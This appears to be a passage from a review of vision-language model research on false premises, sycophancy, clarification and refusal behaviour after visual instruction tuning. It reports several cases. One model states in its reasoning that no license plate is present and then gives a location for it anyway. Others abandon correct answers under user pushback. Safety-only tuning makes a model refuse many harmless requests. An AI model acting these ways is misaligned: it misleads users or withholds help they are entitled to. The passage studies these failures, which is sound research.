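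The data could also train the model to answer that visible objects are missing. GPT-4 worked only from captions, so it could call an object missing when the image shows it. Ten annotators checked 500 examples and judged 85% of the answers acceptable.

### Newspapers and magazines

A model may fail to correct a false premise because it misreads the picture, or because it answers anyway. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PVFH-Bench*, separate these causes by asking four questions about each of 258 photographs. In one of them, a person on a bench is holding a newspaper. Ten models from four families had these average scores:

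| Question | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Is the newspaper in the image? | 97.4% |
| Is the magazine in the image? | 77.8% |
| Where is an absent object that resembles nothing in particular? | 72.8% |
| Where is the magazine? | 43.5% |

The models were fairly good at saying there was no magazine when asked directly, but when the question assumed there was one, they usually gave a location for it.

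Letting a model reason at length before answering made this worse. For the five models that Wang and colleagues tested both ways, average accuracy on the last kind of question fell from 60.9% to 40.2%. More than two thirds of the errors in reasoning mode involved objects that the same model had correctly identified as absent when asked directly. In one case, Qwen3.5-Plus wrote in its reasoning that it was confident the picture contained no license plate but had to answer the question. It then answered that the license plate was to the right of the street sign.

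That is an almost pure case of following the instruction's wording while failing the user. However, the study compares finished models, so it doesn't show which training step caused this behavior. The question format also strongly encourages an answer, since many questions offer only two options, such as the upper or lower half of the image.

The scoring may be too strict about what users want. Someone who calls a newspaper a magazine and asks where it is will usually be happy to get the newspaper's location. One model, Seed-2.0-Lite, often corrected the object and then gave a location, sometimes of the similar object in the picture. Its score on the last kind of question fell from 68.6% to 54.3% when a stricter model judge graded the same answers. The average for all ten models barely changed, at 42.4%.

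### Correction without refusal

*FPCO-Dialog* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by not treating every uncorrected premise as an error. Its test has 1,080 images, each with a ten-turn conversation. The user describes an object correctly for three turns, then repeats the same wrong description for seven. Two model judges decide whether each answer corrects the wrong description.

On average, 20 models corrected the user about 56% of the time when the user named the wrong kind of object, 41% for a wrong attribute and 15% for a wrong location. The low rate for locations may often be harmless. If there is only one bicycle in the picture, a user who wrongly says it is on the right can still get a useful answer about its handlebars. The difference between the first two rates is less certain, because in a smaller check it depended on the choice of words.

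Correction rates varied widely between models, and newer models did not always correct more. GPT-4o corrected 48% of the false descriptions, GPT-5 8% and GPT-5.4 29%. Ma and colleagues caution that the rate doesn't measure helpfulness, and that a model may leave a mistake uncorrected out of tact or because it did not detect it.

A model can correct a user's mistake and still answer the question. When a user asked whether the "cat" on a blanket had its mouth slightly open, Qwen3.6-Plus pointed out that the animal was a dog and then answered yes. Most people would probably want this kind of reply, and it works whether or not the user cares about the mistake.

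### When the user insists

In these conversations, the user's mistake appears only as part of a description, but users can also state a false claim outright or reject a correct answer. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model gives up an accurate answer to agree with the user.

In *PENDULUM* (2025), two models correctly counted three soccer players in a picture, but both agreed when the prompt suggested that there were two. *Have the VLMs Lost Confidence?* (2024) tests how models respond to pushback after they have answered a multiple-choice question about a picture. The user insists on a different option in one of three tones, the strongest of which calls the model's answer ridiculous. None of this gives the model new information about the picture.

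Rabby, Papon and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models*, measured how often models gave up their moral judgements about images after the user disagreed without offering new evidence. Open models did so in 33.5% to 42.9% of cases on average, compared with 7.3% to 16.4% for proprietary models. High initial accuracy did little to prevent this. Moral questions leave more room for honest doubt than the number of soccer players does, so these rates may not apply to visual facts.

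Rabby and colleagues also found that models that were better at correcting their mistakes under pressure gave up more correct answers. This makes the problem hard to fix, because users are often right. A model that never changed its answer would avoid sycophancy but would also reject valid corrections.

The reason a model changes its answer matters. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) looks for signs of that reason in the reasoning the model writes before answering. One sign is that the model reaches the right answer from the image, then switches to the user's answer without citing new visual evidence. Another is that it describes visual features in a way that fits the user's belief, even though the picture isn't ambiguous. Hedging alone after a correct conclusion does not count as a sign.

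Sycophancy is also easy to overestimate. *To See or To Please* (2026) tests models partly with blank images. Earlier versions of the paper counted every answer to a blank image as made up, but many were explicit refusals that pointed out the image was blank. The corrected version lowers the share of cases classed as "visual sycophancy" from 75.9% to 28.1%, raises the share of robust refusals from zero to 47.8%, and withdraws the claim that refusal had disappeared.

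None of these results isolates the effect of instruction tuning. It may contribute, since GPT-4 generated both sides of LLaVA's conversations and probably produced few users who insist on an error. Training on human preferences could also contribute if people reward agreement.

### Asking what the user means

If the picture contains two dogs, the question "What colour is the dog?" is ambiguous, though it has no false premise. A model could pick one dog, ask which one the user means, or describe both.

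Jian, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Ask*, argue that training biases models toward answering rather than asking. They built an automatic pipeline that pairs ambiguous questions with clarifying ones, and report that models trained on these pairs asked reasonable questions. Users' replies then helped the models answer more accurately and specifically.

The cause is similar to that in the missing-dog case. A model trained only on examples that answer immediately gets no practice in asking for clarification. The remedy also has a similar drawback, because a model that asks too often wastes the user's time. When the image shows two dogs, answering "The one on the left is brown and the other is white" is quicker than asking which dog the user means. Asking makes more sense when there are many possible meanings, or when a wrong guess would produce a long and useless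 answer.

### Refusals after visual tuning

Some requests are clear and have a true answer, but a model should still decline them because the answer could hurt the user or someone else. Developers usually train a backbone LLM to refuse such requests before anyone adds image input.

In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) tested whether such refusals persist after visual instruction tuning. They gave the same text-only questions to three vision-language models and the language models they were built on. One set contains 200 harmful requests and 250 safe ones that sound alarming, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process.

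| Model | Harmful requests answered | Safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 9.5% | 74.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, built on it | 26.5% | 91.2% |
| Vicuna-13B | 5.5% | 75.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, built on it | 10.0% | 85.2% |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 3.0% | 68.4% |
| MiniGPT-v2, built on it | 16.5% | 88.8% |

Visual tuning weakened refusals in all three pairs. It also reduced over-refusal (declining harmless requests), which was an improvement for users with harmless questions. The models had become more likely to answer in general, as one would expect from training on examples that nearly always contain an answer.

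Zong and colleagues also found harmful content in LLaVA-1.5's training data. A classifier flagged 247 examples, many of them probably from the ShareGPT conversations. Removing them and retraining lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's rate on harmful requests only from 26.5% to 22.5%, still far above Vicuna's 9.5%. The classifier may have missed some harmful examples, but most of the loss of safety seems to come from ordinary ones.

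The team counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as compliance, so even a vague or useless reply counted against a model. They also checked the answers with a separate safety classifier. The models date from 2023, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

### What safety examples restore

To restore the refusals, Zong and colleagues made VLGuard, a training set of 2,000 images with about 3,000 instructions and answers. Just under half of the images are harmful, and their example answers explain why. Each of the other images comes with a safe instruction and an unsafe one, so the model has to decide from the instruction whether to help.

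They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on this set, with and without 5,000 examples from its original training data:

| Share of requests answered | Original | VLGuard only | With 5,000 ordinary examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, text only | 26.5% | 0.0% | 6.0% |
| Harmful requests about safe images | 87.5% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Requests about harmful images | 72.6% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Safe but alarming requests, text only | 91.2% | 41.6% | 80.8% |

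Training on safety examples alone made the model refuse most safe requests that sounded alarming. Adding ordinary examples largely fixed this. The final model answered fewer harmful requests than Vicuna and more of the safe ones, so the training did more than recover what the backbone had lost.

The middle rows come from a test that the team built the same way as the training set, which probably makes the improvement look larger. There is some evidence of transfer, though, since a model trained without the privacy examples still refused all the privacy-related harmful images. Text-only safety examples did not transfer well to images, leaving the rate for harmful requests about safe images at 85.1%.

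Three people compared the answers that models gave to 30 ordinary requests before and after safety training. They preferred the new answers 42% to 55% of the time, depending on the model, so the training did not clearly make the answers more or less helpful. However, 30 requests are too few to detect a small loss in helpfulness.

### The cost of doubting good questions

Training a model to spot false premises carries a similar risk. In *Judge Before Answer*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) generated questions with true and false premises of 13 types, from visible objects to common sense. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on example answers and then with GRPO, which included a reward for coherent reasoning.

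Their main score rose from 75.9 to 79.5. Li and colleagues describe it as the share of all questions for which the model correctly identifies a false premise, but their formula also counts true premises. If it is in fact overall accuracy, it fits their other two scores, and the three together imply these approximate rates:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| False premises that the model caught | 64% | 70% |
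| True premises that it wrongly rejected | 12% | 11% |

The training improved both rates slightly. But the same scores imply that about half of the test questions have a false premise, which is surely much more than in ordinary use. If only 20 of 1,000 user questions had one, the trained model would catch 14 of them and wrongly flag about 110 of the other 980, or nearly eight good questions for every false premise it caught.

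Models may raise fewer false alarms in ordinary conversation. In FPCO-Dialog, they needlessly corrected only about 1% of the accurate descriptions, which would be about 10 of the 980 questions. But every accurate description came before the first false one, so Ma and colleagues' result doesn't show whether a model that has started correcting a user will also doubt accurate descriptions.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on how the model responds when it doubts a request. If it needlessly says "that looks more like a newspaper" and then answers, the user loses a few seconds, but a needless refusal leaves them without an answer. Developers can therefore tolerate more false alarms about harmless details than about whether to help at all.

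### The data or the method?

Most of these failures, such as naming the colour of a dog that isn't in the image, seem to come from the training data rather than from instruction tuning itself. LRV-Instruction and VLGuard changed models' behaviour by changing the training examples, while keeping supervised fine-tuning and the same loss.

But with this method, developers decide how often a model should object when they choose its training examples. A one-sided set makes the model one-sided too, as happened with training on the misleading instructions alone and on the safety examples alone. An equal mix worked best on Liu, Lin and colleagues' test, but a different mix might work better on a test with a more realistic share of false premises.

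Imitation can reward a model for claims that its image encoder can't support, as with the small objects in LLaVA's examples. For example, a model that can't distinguish a newspaper from a magazine may learn to answer that an image contains no magazine when it does.
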